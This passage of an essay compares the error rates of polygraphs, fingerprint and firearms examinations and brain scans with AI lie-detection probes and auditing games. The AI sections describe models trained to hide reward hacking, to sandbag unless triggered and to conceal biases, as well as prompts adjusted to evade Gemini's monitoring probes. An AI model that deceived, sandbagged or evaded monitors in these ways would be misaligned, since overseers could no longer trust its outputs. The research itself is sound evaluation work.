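The same difficulty arises in judging a single reply from one model. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy of 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B is an average over many trivia answers, and the probe was at chance when the same model denied knowing the user's gender. To interpret a flag on one reply, an investigator therefore has to decide which group of replies that reply belongs to, and it may not resemble any group researchers have tested.

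AI researchers have an advantage over people who test human suspects, because they can put the same question to fresh copies of a model as often as they like. The new evidence comes from new replies, since rereading the activations for one fixed reply would give the same numbers. If lies and honest replies differ by 0.8 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, and the errors on separate replies are independent, averaging the scores of n replies multiplies the difference by √n. 17 replies would then be enough to reduce the error rate from 34 to 5 per cent.

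Errors are often not independent, though. A probe that mistakes disobedience for dishonesty may make the same mistake on every reply, and averaging would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Averaging can strengthen a claim about how the model generally responds to a question, but the reply that led to the investigation may have been an exception.

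## Field studies, screening and the arithmetic of rare lies

Researchers who study polygraph tests in real criminal investigations have to find out afterwards who lied, and they usually rely on confessions. But police normally interrogate only the suspects who fail the test. A guilty person who passes therefore rarely confesses, so studies of confirmed cases usually leave out that error. An innocent person who fails rarely confesses either, and that error comes to light only if investigators later find the real culprit.

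### Confessions that follow from the test

The National Research Council gives an example of how much relying on confessions to confirm guilt can inflate a test's score. Suppose 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph, and 200 fail and 100 pass, so the true positive rate is 67 per cent. Later, 30 per cent of those who failed confess, but only 10 per cent of those who passed. Researchers then have 60 confirmed cases in which the test was right and 10 in which it was wrong, and they report a true positive rate of 86 per cent. With the same confession rates, they would report a real rate of 80 per cent as 92 per cent.

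Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, compared the charts of 177 guilty US Army suspects who had confessed with those of 61 whose guilt was established by other evidence, such as surveillance tapes or urine tests. If confessions come mainly from the easy cases, the confessors' charts should look more deceptive, but the two groups' software-generated scores did not differ significantly.

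This is evidence against a large bias, at least in the Army, but two of the three researchers worked for the Defense Department's polygraph institute, and the third had run the FBI's polygraph unit. They limit their conclusion to agencies with similar practices. Army investigators tested only the main suspects and gathered other evidence at the same time, so they had a better chance than most investigators of catching a guilty suspect who had passed. The study also provides little evidence about false accusations, because only 16 innocent suspects met its criteria.

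Patrick and Iacono had found a more worrying pattern in Vancouver police files in 1991. As Krapohl and colleagues recount, examiners who scored the charts without knowing the facts were right about 98 per cent of the guilty suspects but did little better than chance on the innocent ones. Critics replied that some of the "innocent" suspects had been hiding something related. One man truthfully denied stealing a diamond ring, but he had sold it after his brother stole it.

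A confession can also be false. In *Lie Detection in the Courts*, Rakoff describes a case he handled as a judge after the September 2001 attacks. A security guard at a hotel beside the World Trade Center claimed to have found a pilot's radio in the room of a guest, Abdullah Higazy. Higazy denied owning it and asked for a polygraph. For three hours the FBI examiner kept telling him he was lying, until he said perhaps the radio was his. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI. Days later an airline pilot came to collect the radio, and the guard turned out to have invented the story. If the pilot had never come back, a study that relied on confessions could have counted this test as a success.

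The psychologist David Lykken proposed a cleaner experiment, in which the FBI would give its usual polygraph tests but file the results away without interrogating anyone because of them. A panel would later decide from the other evidence who had been guilty. Krapohl and colleagues call this impractical, since the FBI is unlikely to ignore one of its tools while it has serious crimes to solve. An AI developer could easily do it by recording a probe's scores without acting on them. If the developer investigates only the replies the probe flags, it will have the same problem as the police, because it won't find the lies the probe missed.

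### What the 2003 review found

The council's committee found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy and accepted 57. Its criteria included having both guilty and innocent participants, independent evidence of who was lying, and scorers who did not know the answer. The committee compared the studies using an accuracy index that is the same as the AUROC.

The National Research Council reports a median AUROC of 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, with the middle half of the results between 0.81 and 0.91. For seven sets of field data, covering 582 examinations, the median was 0.89. An AUROC is not the percentage of verdicts that were correct. Among studies with a false positive rate of roughly 10 per cent, the true positive rate ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

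The slightly higher field figure is not very reassuring because of how field researchers confirm their cases. Field examiners also usually know something about the case before they start, and their expectations can affect how they run the test. The committee thought the laboratory figures were probably too high as well. It based this on experience with medical tests, which seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations, because developers tend to try them on clear-cut cases under ideal conditions. The committee found no good evidence for some polygraph examiners' claim that real suspects are easier to read than laboratory subjects because they have more to lose. Fear of a false accusation could just as well make honest suspects look guilty.

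The review concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people who have not trained to beat them. Supporters of the polygraph have cited it as evidence of 90 per cent accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) calls this a misreading and says the error rate is still unknown. It also found that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003.

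The committee was more pessimistic about screening, in which an agency tests employees it doesn't suspect of anything specific. The examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. An employee who once said too much to a spouse may not know the truthful answer. Only four of the 57 studies simulated screening, all using mock crimes, and the one field study of real screening was flawed.

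### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test does badly when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The National Research Council illustrates this with 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected polygraphs to achieve in practice. The last column below is calculated from the council's counts.

| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
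|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5 per cent |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5 per cent |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that cleared every employee without testing would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

The number of false alarms for each spy caught is

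false alarms per catch = FPR × (1 − p) ÷ (TPR × p)

where FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate and p is the base rate. With the looser threshold, the FPR is 16 per cent and the TPR is 80 per cent, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 there are about 200 false alarms per catch. If the same test is given to criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, there is one false alarm for every five catches, and 83 per cent of those who fail are guilty. A detective and a personnel officer could therefore both describe their experience of the polygraph accurately and disagree completely about whether it works.

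Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. To make half of the flagged employees real spies while still catching eight, the test would need a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent, a level of accuracy that none of the 57 studies came close to.

The committee concluded that polygraphs are not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. If agencies used them anyway, it said, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which security agencies don't have.

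Screening may still deter spies or prompt people to make admissions. The National Research Council accepts this but says these effects depend on whether people believe the machine works. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with a fake one they think is real. Officials may also believe the machine works and relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

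### Polygraph screening since the review

The committee had written its review for the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1999 the department began planning polygraph tests for about 800 employees, and Congress expanded the programme that autumn to cover 13,000, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003). The department stopped screening job applicants in October 2006, and stopped testing current employees unless it had a specific reason, according to an updated version of that report (Cumming, 2007).

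Other agencies kept the polygraph, and the US government has recently used it to look for people who talk to journalists. A former CIA officer writes in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that the Trump administration ordered a wave of tests across the executive branch in 2025. That October, the defence secretary's staff proposed random tests for more than 5,000 people at the Pentagon, according to a Salon opinion article, *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026). In August 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which coordinates military operations. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that the investigators asked members whether they had given classified information to the press, and about leaks on munitions shortages.

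A leak inquiry falls somewhere between a criminal case and routine screening, because the questions are fairly specific and the base rate is higher than for espionage. Suppose one of the 50 was the source. At the looser threshold in the council's example, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of catching that person and wrongly flag about eight others, so anyone who failed would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of being the source. That might help investigators decide whose phone records to examine first, but it would be a poor reason to end someone's career. Random testing of 5,000 people at the same threshold would wrongly flag about 800.

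Courts mostly exclude polygraph results, but a security agency can act on them without going to court. The former CIA officer says that agencies have halted security clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even without documented disqualifying behaviour. The committee advised against this. The officer also thinks the polygraph is powerful because it gets people to confess. Justice Department officials may have been counting on confessions. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, citing Bloomberg, describes a meeting at which the attorney general's chief of staff gave political appointees 48 hours to admit to a leak or face possible polygraph tests.

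### A hundred lies in a million replies

The same arithmetic applies to a lie detector that checks every reply a chatbot gives. Suppose a model writes a million replies, 100 of them lies, and a probe catches 73 per cent of lies (the corrected figure for Goldowsky-Dill's probe) with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The probe will miss 27 lies and raise 73 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real.

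Nobody knows how often deployed models lie, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often they do. If 1 reply in 100 were a lie, 42 per cent of the alarms would be real. If 1 in 10,000 were, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007 per cent for half the alarms to be real. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a probe had a rate that low, researchers would have to run it on about 41,000 independent honest replies without a false alarm.

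A second check can make a high number of false alarms acceptable. Suppose another test is run only on the flagged replies, and it confirms 90 per cent of the real lies and 1 per cent of the false alarms. About 66 lies and 100 honest replies remain, so 40 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. Because the second test is run on only about 1 per cent of all replies, it could cost 100 times as much per reply as the probe and only about double the total cost.

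This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If role-play sets off both, the second test might confirm thousands of the first test's false alarms. A second test also cannot recover the 27 lies the probe missed. False alarms must do little harm before someone checks them. An unnecessary second look at a reply wastes a little computing, but a developer that withdrew a model or accused it of a hidden goal after every alarm would nearly always be wrong.

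A good second check for lies may not exist. Anyone can look up the date of a battle and find that a model got it wrong, but that doesn't show the model knew its answer was false. No reference source can confirm or refute a model's denial that it has a secret goal. Another language model can read the first one's written reasoning, as the judge did in the experiments by Cooney and colleagues, but it would miss a goal that the first model kept out of that reasoning.

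When lies are rare, it is also hard to count the ones the probe misses. In the example, the 27 missed lies are spread among about 990,000 unflagged replies, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 37,000 replies for each lie found. Developers could instead add known lies to the traffic and count how many the probe catches. The National Research Council suggested something similar for polygraphs, with trained actors posing as job applicants. But the planted lies would have to resemble the real ones, and developers do not know what those look like.

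### Probes that monitor Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect when people ask Gemini, its chatbot, for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed the probes the company has deployed in public versions of Gemini. These probes read activations that Gemini already computes while processing a prompt, so they require very little extra computation. Because they look for requests for help with an attack rather than for lies, researchers can usually label examples from the text alone, without having to work out what a model believes.

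The task is still difficult because requests from attackers closely resemble those from people defending their own systems. The team therefore gave false alarms the most weight when it set its thresholds. It also tested a two-stage system with two thresholds. This system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model for a second check.

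In one test, the language model read only 8 per cent of the prompts, and combining it with the probe produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Another version cost about a fiftieth as much as having the language model read every prompt. Unlike in the example above, the probe's most confident alarms get no second check in this arrangement. That may be reasonable when an alarm leads to a refused request, but it would be harder to defend if an alarm led to an accusation.

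The team also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over every token, 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 barely change the result. One of the new designs therefore uses the highest scores instead of the average, and did better on long prompts. But attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to get past the monitor still succeeded about as often as before.

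### People who try to beat the test

The polygraph figures in the 2003 review come from people who had not trained to beat the test. The National Research Council found that, in some laboratory conditions, certain countermeasures apparently let liars pass as truthful. It could not say how much accuracy would fall in practice, or whether examiners could reliably detect countermeasures. A spy has more reason to prepare than a student volunteer does, so even a test with an index of 0.90 may catch fewer than the eight spies in the example.

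Participants with suitable training also easily defeated an fMRI brain scan test in an experiment by Ganis and colleagues, published in 2011 and cited by Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen. Training an AI model against a detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

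## Blind error-rate studies in forensic science and AI auditing

Researchers who study real lies seldom know for certain who lied. Fingerprints are easier to study because researchers can collect the prints themselves and know which finger left each one. They can then show examiners pairs of prints without saying which pairs match, and count the mistakes. Forensic scientists call this kind of blind error-rate study a black-box study because it measures how accurate the examiners' conclusions are without considering how they reached them, according to the National Institute of Justice.

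### Why forensic methods came under review

Courts had relied on fingerprints for about a century before anyone ran a large blind error-rate study. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, and a committee at its laboratory later recommended testing how well examiners perform. In 2009 the National Research Council, which had earlier reviewed the polygraph, reported on forensic science as a whole. It concluded that DNA analysis was the only method research had shown could consistently link evidence to a particular person or source. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* describes the report as a turning point that was especially critical of methods in which an examiner compares two patterns by eye.

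The FBI then reviewed its examiners' testimony about hairs they had compared under a microscope. In 2015 it announced that it had found erroneous statements in 257 (96 per cent) of the 268 trials where this testimony had counted against the defendant. These figures show how often examiners overstated their evidence, not how often they matched a hair to the wrong person, which nobody had properly measured.

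In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, said that a forensic method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that have been measured and suit its intended use. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a decision is repeatable if the same examiner would make it again, and reproducible if another examiner would make it too. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in a particular court case be able to use the method reliably and actually have done so. Because most of these methods depend on human judgement, PCAST recommended blind studies to measure their accuracy.

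By this standard, bite mark comparison, microscopic hair comparison, firearms comparison and matching a shoe print to one particular shoe all lacked foundational validity, as did the usual ways of interpreting mixed DNA from several people. Fingerprint comparison met the standard, but PCAST warned that its false positive rate was probably higher than jurors assumed.

### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

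The fingerprint study that followed the Madrid mistake was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Ulery and colleagues. Its 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience, and each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had one print like those left at crime scenes and one taken from a known person. The pairs were meant to be difficult, so the researchers found the non-matching ones by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for close lookalikes.

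When the prints came from different fingers, examiners wrongly declared a match 6 times in 4,083 comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5 per cent of the time. Eighty-five per cent of examiners made at least one error of this second kind, though 65 per cent said they knew of none in their careers since training. Missed matches in ordinary casework may go undiscovered, so even long experience is a poor guide to how often they happen.

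No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's verdict would probably have caught all six errors. In practice the second examiner often knows the verdict, and Scurich and Albright (2026) argue in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that this tends to reinforce mistakes rather than catch them.

The FBI has since adopted a larger search system that can find even closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested whether this had led to more false matches. They gave each of 156 examiners 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching ones, without telling them the proportion.

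| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| No match | 4.2 per cent | 69.8 per cent |
| Inconclusive | 17.5 per cent | 12.9 per cent |
| Print too poor to use | 15.8 per cent | 17.2 per cent |

The researchers found no evidence that false matches had become more common. But even a false-match rate of 0.2 per cent can matter when an examiner works through a list of candidates from a database. If only 1 pair in 100 matched, examiners comparing 10,000 pairs would declare about 63 true matches and 20 false ones, so roughly a quarter of the declared matches would be wrong. If half the pairs matched, only about 1 in 300 declared matches would be wrong.

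### Cartridge cases and the inconclusive answer

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. In many older studies, every cartridge case had a match somewhere in the set, so examiners only had to find the closest one. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, included cartridge cases with no match, as happens in real investigations. They collected 1,811 comparisons from 228 examiners, using two models of pistol that had been in public circulation.

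For pairs fired from different guns, the examiners made 5 false identifications, correctly ruled out a match 572 times and answered "inconclusive" 323 times. For pairs fired from the same gun, they made 851 correct identifications, wrongly ruled out a match once and answered "inconclusive" 59 times. The error rates depend heavily on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

| Inconclusive answers counted as | False positive rate | False negative rate |
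|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 ÷ 900 = 0.6 per cent | 1 ÷ 911 = 0.1 per cent |
| Left out | 5 ÷ 577 = 0.9 per cent | 1 ÷ 852 = 0.1 per cent |
| Wrong | 328 ÷ 900 = 36.4 per cent | 60 ÷ 911 = 6.6 per cent |

None of these ways of scoring inconclusive answers is satisfactory. If they count as correct, an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. Leaving them out means scoring examiners only on the pairs they felt sure about. Counting them as wrong penalizes an admission of doubt as much as a false accusation. Some scholars would have a panel of experts decide whether each pair contained enough information for a definite answer, but then an examiner who correctly identified a gun could be marked wrong because the panel had judged the pair inconclusive.

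Guyll and colleagues regard an inconclusive answer as neither right nor wrong, and recommend publishing all the counts. This seems the best solution, because readers can then see that examiners almost never declared a match to the wrong gun but ruled it out only 64 per cent of the time. Inconclusive answers were much more common when the guns were different, so such an answer should multiply the odds that they were different by about 5.6. It is therefore evidence in the defendant's favour, and the team wants prosecutors to disclose it.

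A 2023 proficiency test, which laboratories use to check their staff, had much worse results. Three of its bullets came from a different gun that was similar to the known one. Scurich and Albright report that examiners wrongly matched these bullets 19.2 per cent of the time, or 37 per cent if inconclusive answers are left out. The examiners' professional association concluded that the mistakes were genuine, and that some examiners had guessed, relied on irrelevant expectations or treated a lack of disagreement as a match.

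Scurich and Albright also blame the tests' design. Error rates on the tests are usually 1 per cent or less, and the president of the company that sells them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. The 19.2 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the normal error rate either, because all three bullets came from one gun, whose marks may have been unusually misleading. The company also says its tests do not establish error rates for the profession.

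### Who takes the test

Critics also question whether the examiners in these studies are typical. Most of Ulery's participants were volunteers, as were all 173 in an FBI firearms study by Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. That study estimated a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent for bullets (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.4) and found that a few examiners made most of the errors. In the 2025 fingerprint study, a single examiner made more than half of the false matches, so the false positive rate would have been less than half as high without that person. If careless examiners are less likely to volunteer, the published rates are too low. Ulery and colleagues say a representative sample is impractical because nobody has a list of all US examiners.

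*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines how missing answers can have a similar effect. To and Cuellar (2026) give counts in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that imply about 9 per cent of the assigned comparisons are missing. Examiners could not skip a hard pair and go on to the next, but they could stop altogether. If 2 per cent of the missing answers on non-matching pairs would have been false matches, the false positive rate would nearly double.

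Another concern is who runs the studies. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Abebe, Hardt and colleagues looked at eight validation studies of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA. The head of the company that makes the program co-authored seven of them and is thanked in the eighth for his guidance. Abebe and colleagues propose letting the defence choose test cases that resemble the defendant's own.

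Examiners can reply that the test pairs were deliberately hard and that laboratories have further checks, so real mistakes may be rarer. This is plausible but needs measuring. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022), the 79 examiners questioned typically put their profession's false positive rate at 1 per cent, but very few could name a study to support that figure. Prosecutors objected to PCAST's standard itself. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit, and in 2021 it argued that blind studies are not the only way to validate a method.

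The dispute matters in court because judges may consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit it. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4 to 3 that a firearms examiner should not have testified, without qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's gun. The majority would have allowed testimony that the marks were consistent with that gun, but thought the research did not support the stronger claim, partly because of the unresolved problem of inconclusive answers.

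### Searching AI models for hidden behaviours

AI researchers have started to run blind tests called auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The game included no clean model, so, like the ring-and-watch experiments, it could not measure false alarms.

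In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners did include clean models. One group prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and the other three were clean, but the group had altered them to look suspicious. A team of three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. They could read the models' answers, try any prompt and apply deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill's design to the activations. They later had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models. The table gives the auditors' final probability that each model was sandbagging.

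| Model | What it was | Suspicion without training | Suspicion with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Clean, overuses double negatives | 92 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many kinds of test | 25 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Maple | Clean, sometimes switches languages | 91 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges only | 93 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Yew | Clean, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

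At first the auditors judged only Oak correctly. They suspected all three clean models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging. Yew's padding made it look like a large model performing suspiciously badly. Even the verdict on Oak was partly luck, since the auditors suspected it most on a set of reasoning problems where it was performing at full ability.

Training helped the auditors catch Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after a single correct example, which suggested that it had been holding back. The auditors ended with two correct verdicts out of five. They caught one sandbagging model but still suspected two of the three clean ones. They rated their suspicion of Maple and Oak at 49 per cent each, which the organisers scored as correct for Maple and a miss for Oak, though a fingerprint examiner would probably have called both inconclusive.

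Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, because they correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests. But they also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them. Even accurate probe readings are of little use to auditors who cannot tell beforehand that they are accurate.

Taylor and colleagues say their game cannot provide detection rates because it had only one team of auditors and very few models. Even if the clean models had been a random sample, three false alarms on three models would be compatible with an underlying false positive rate as low as 29 per cent. The sample was not random, because the makers of these models had designed them to cause false alarms.

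### Replacing the auditors with software

Human auditors are slow and cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. The agent could talk to the model and, in most versions of the test, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

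With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most helpful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the easiest type of model, but on average made the agent slightly worse with models whose makers had used the stronger method to prevent confessions. One of these tools, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

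False accusations do not lower these success rates. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, but a human investigator given those ten accusations would still have to work out which was true. All 56 models also had something to find. Cooney and colleagues doubt that such models hold the beliefs ascribed to them, though this matters less when the task is to find a behaviour.

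In July 2026, 19 teams competed to pick out the lies among the replies of several models. The organisers, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, had labelled the replies by comparing them with what each model said when it was under no pressure to lie. In one track, teams could read the conversations, question the model and use a small trusted model as a judge. In the other, they could also read the activations. EleutherAI, a research organisation, led both tracks for most of the month, but another team overtook it on the last day. EleutherAI reports a balanced accuracy of 0.89 with activations and 0.83 without. The published scores do not show how often it mistook an honest reply for a lie.

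The winning scores are weak evidence of how well internal readings work, because EleutherAI's detector mostly had the judge check whether each reply was factually correct. It used a probe only when a conversation involved software tools and contained no claim the judge could check. When the team later tested five linear probes on many other datasets, each probe ranked lies as more honest than honest replies on at least one dataset.

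It may be possible to detect that a model is hiding knowledge without examining its internals. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a model could always answer and 60 that it never could, and attached the same denial of knowledge to each. Language models that judged only this text had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge, since language models tend to know the same things.

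Teams could also submit a new detector every half hour and see its score, so they may have tuned their detectors to that data. Fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study, by contrast, could not go back to an earlier comparison. The organisers planned to decide the final ranking on hidden data, but had not announced the results when EleutherAI published its account.

### Clean models and independent auditors

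To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of clean models, researchers would need to run it on 59 clean models without a false alarm. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, they would need 299. The sandbagging game had three clean models. Building hundreds would be expensive, though researchers could make many variants of a few base models, as AuditBench did with its 14 behaviours. These variants would share many quirks, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

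It is also hard to be sure that a model is clean. A fingerprint researcher knows whose finger left a print, but a model's makers know only what they deliberately trained into it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their agent may find troubling behaviour that the base model already had. The benchmark would count this as a wrong guess, even though the problem is real.

Reproducibility has hardly been tested in AI auditing. In the 2011 fingerprint study, an average of 23 examiners judged each pair of prints, so the researchers could tell that no two examiners had made the same false match. Running one AI agent 16 times shows whether that agent repeats its result, but not whether a different auditor would agree. Copies of one agent may also miss the same things, so a second copy may not catch the first one's mistakes, whereas a second fingerprint examiner often would catch another examiner's.

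AI developers have one advantage over crime laboratories in running blind tests. Ulery and colleagues say that, ideally, examiners would not know they were being tested, but fake cases are hard to slip into work that involves physical evidence. An AI developer could simply add clean models and models with known hidden behaviours to its auditors' ordinary work.

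## Clinical brain scans checked against patients' outcomes

Detecting covert awareness, meaning awareness that a patient cannot show by speaking or moving, is probably medicine's most developed use of brain signals to infer a hidden mental state. Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on prints whose source is already known, but neurologists have no comparable way to check whether an unresponsive patient is aware, because the usual way to find out is to ask the patient. Some patients later recover, however, and researchers can then check whether early brain readings distinguished them from those who did not.

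Wrong predictions of recovery can be fatal, because doctors and families rely on them when deciding whether to withdraw life support. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* reports that they often decide within weeks of the injury and that the predictions are frequently wrong.

### Imagining a game of tennis

Doctors look for awareness at the bedside by asking the patient to do something, such as make a fist. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show slight but definite signs, such as following a moving object with their eyes. An aware patient who cannot move at all will fail this examination.

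In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues used fMRI to scan a 23-year-old woman five months after a car accident left her in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. The tennis request produced activity in a region involved in planning movement, and the home request produced activity in regions involved in navigation. The team could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

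A response to a command is much better evidence of awareness than activity that follows a sound. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* points out that some patients' brains process speech without any evidence that the processing is conscious. Inferring awareness from active language areas would be another reverse inference of the kind Poldrack criticised. In the tennis task, the patient has to understand the instruction, remember it, carry it out for half a minute and then stop. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might set off the activity automatically. Owen's team replied that an automatic response would fade quickly, whereas the woman's lasted until they told her to rest. A healthy volunteer who heard a sentence about a man who enjoyed tennis, but was not told to imagine anything, showed no such activity.

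Following the researcher's instructions was a confound in the brain-scan experiments on lying, but it is what researchers want to detect in these clinical scans. Following an instruction is not the same as having conscious experience, but most people would accept it as good evidence of consciousness, as they do when a patient squeezes a doctor's hand when asked.

After Owen's single case, Monti and colleagues (2010) tried the method on 54 patients, 23 in a vegetative state and 31 minimally conscious. Five could change their brain activity on request. When doctors examined those five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two.

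The team also asked one of the five patients yes-or-no questions about his family, telling him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and being at home for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, and the sixth produced no usable response. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32. The evidence is unusually good because relatives could confirm the answers.

### Three patients and a disputed statistic

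Scanners are expensive, and many intensive-care patients are too ill to be moved to one. In 2011 Cruse and colleagues reported that they could detect covert awareness at the bedside with EEG. They asked patients to imagine clenching a hand in some blocks of trials and wiggling their toes in others, and trained a classifier to tell the two tasks apart. It appeared to succeed for 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state.

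Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013), in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, examined the same recordings and reached a different conclusion. They did not dispute the classifier's accuracy figures. The problem was that Cruse's team had treated every trial as an independent coin toss when testing whether those figures were better than chance.

Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 trials right. If the trials are independent, guessing would do at least that well about 3 per cent of the time, which most researchers would call significant. But if the trials come in runs of five that always succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent results, 12 of them correct, and guessing would do at least that well about 25 per cent of the time.

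Real recordings aren't so extreme, but muscle tension and alertness drift slowly, so neighbouring trials resemble each other. The drift can also make it easier for a classifier to tell hand trials from toe trials, whatever the patient is imagining. If a patient's neck muscles tighten over several minutes, for example, a block of hand trials will differ from the toe trials that follow it. Cruse's team had tested their classifier on neighbouring blocks, so drift could have raised its accuracy in this way.

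Goldfine and colleagues found that the trials were not independent in any of the three patients, and that in two of them neighbouring blocks were also related in a way the original method assumed they were not. When they used a test that needed neither assumption, they no longer found evidence for any of the three. The healthy volunteers' recordings mostly satisfied both assumptions, and the new test still detected their imagined movements. The original statistics were therefore adequate for the volunteers, who had helped to validate them, but not for the patients, whose recordings contained far more interference.

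Cruse and colleagues defended their method in a published reply, and the reanalysis does not show that the three patients were unaware. Goldfine and colleagues agreed with a referee that a complicated pattern can carry a signal that simpler tests miss, but noted that the patients did not show the drop in certain brain rhythms that the volunteers showed when they imagined moving. Another referee, a clinician, wrote that a diagnostic test should be judged by whether it reliably predicts outcomes that matter to patients.

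### Recovery a year later

In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury* (2019), Jan Claassen and colleagues studied 104 patients in one intensive care unit, enrolling them consecutively rather than choosing promising cases. The patients heard repeated instructions to keep opening and closing a hand, or to stop. The researchers then used a classifier to check whether a patient's EEG differed consistently after the two instructions.

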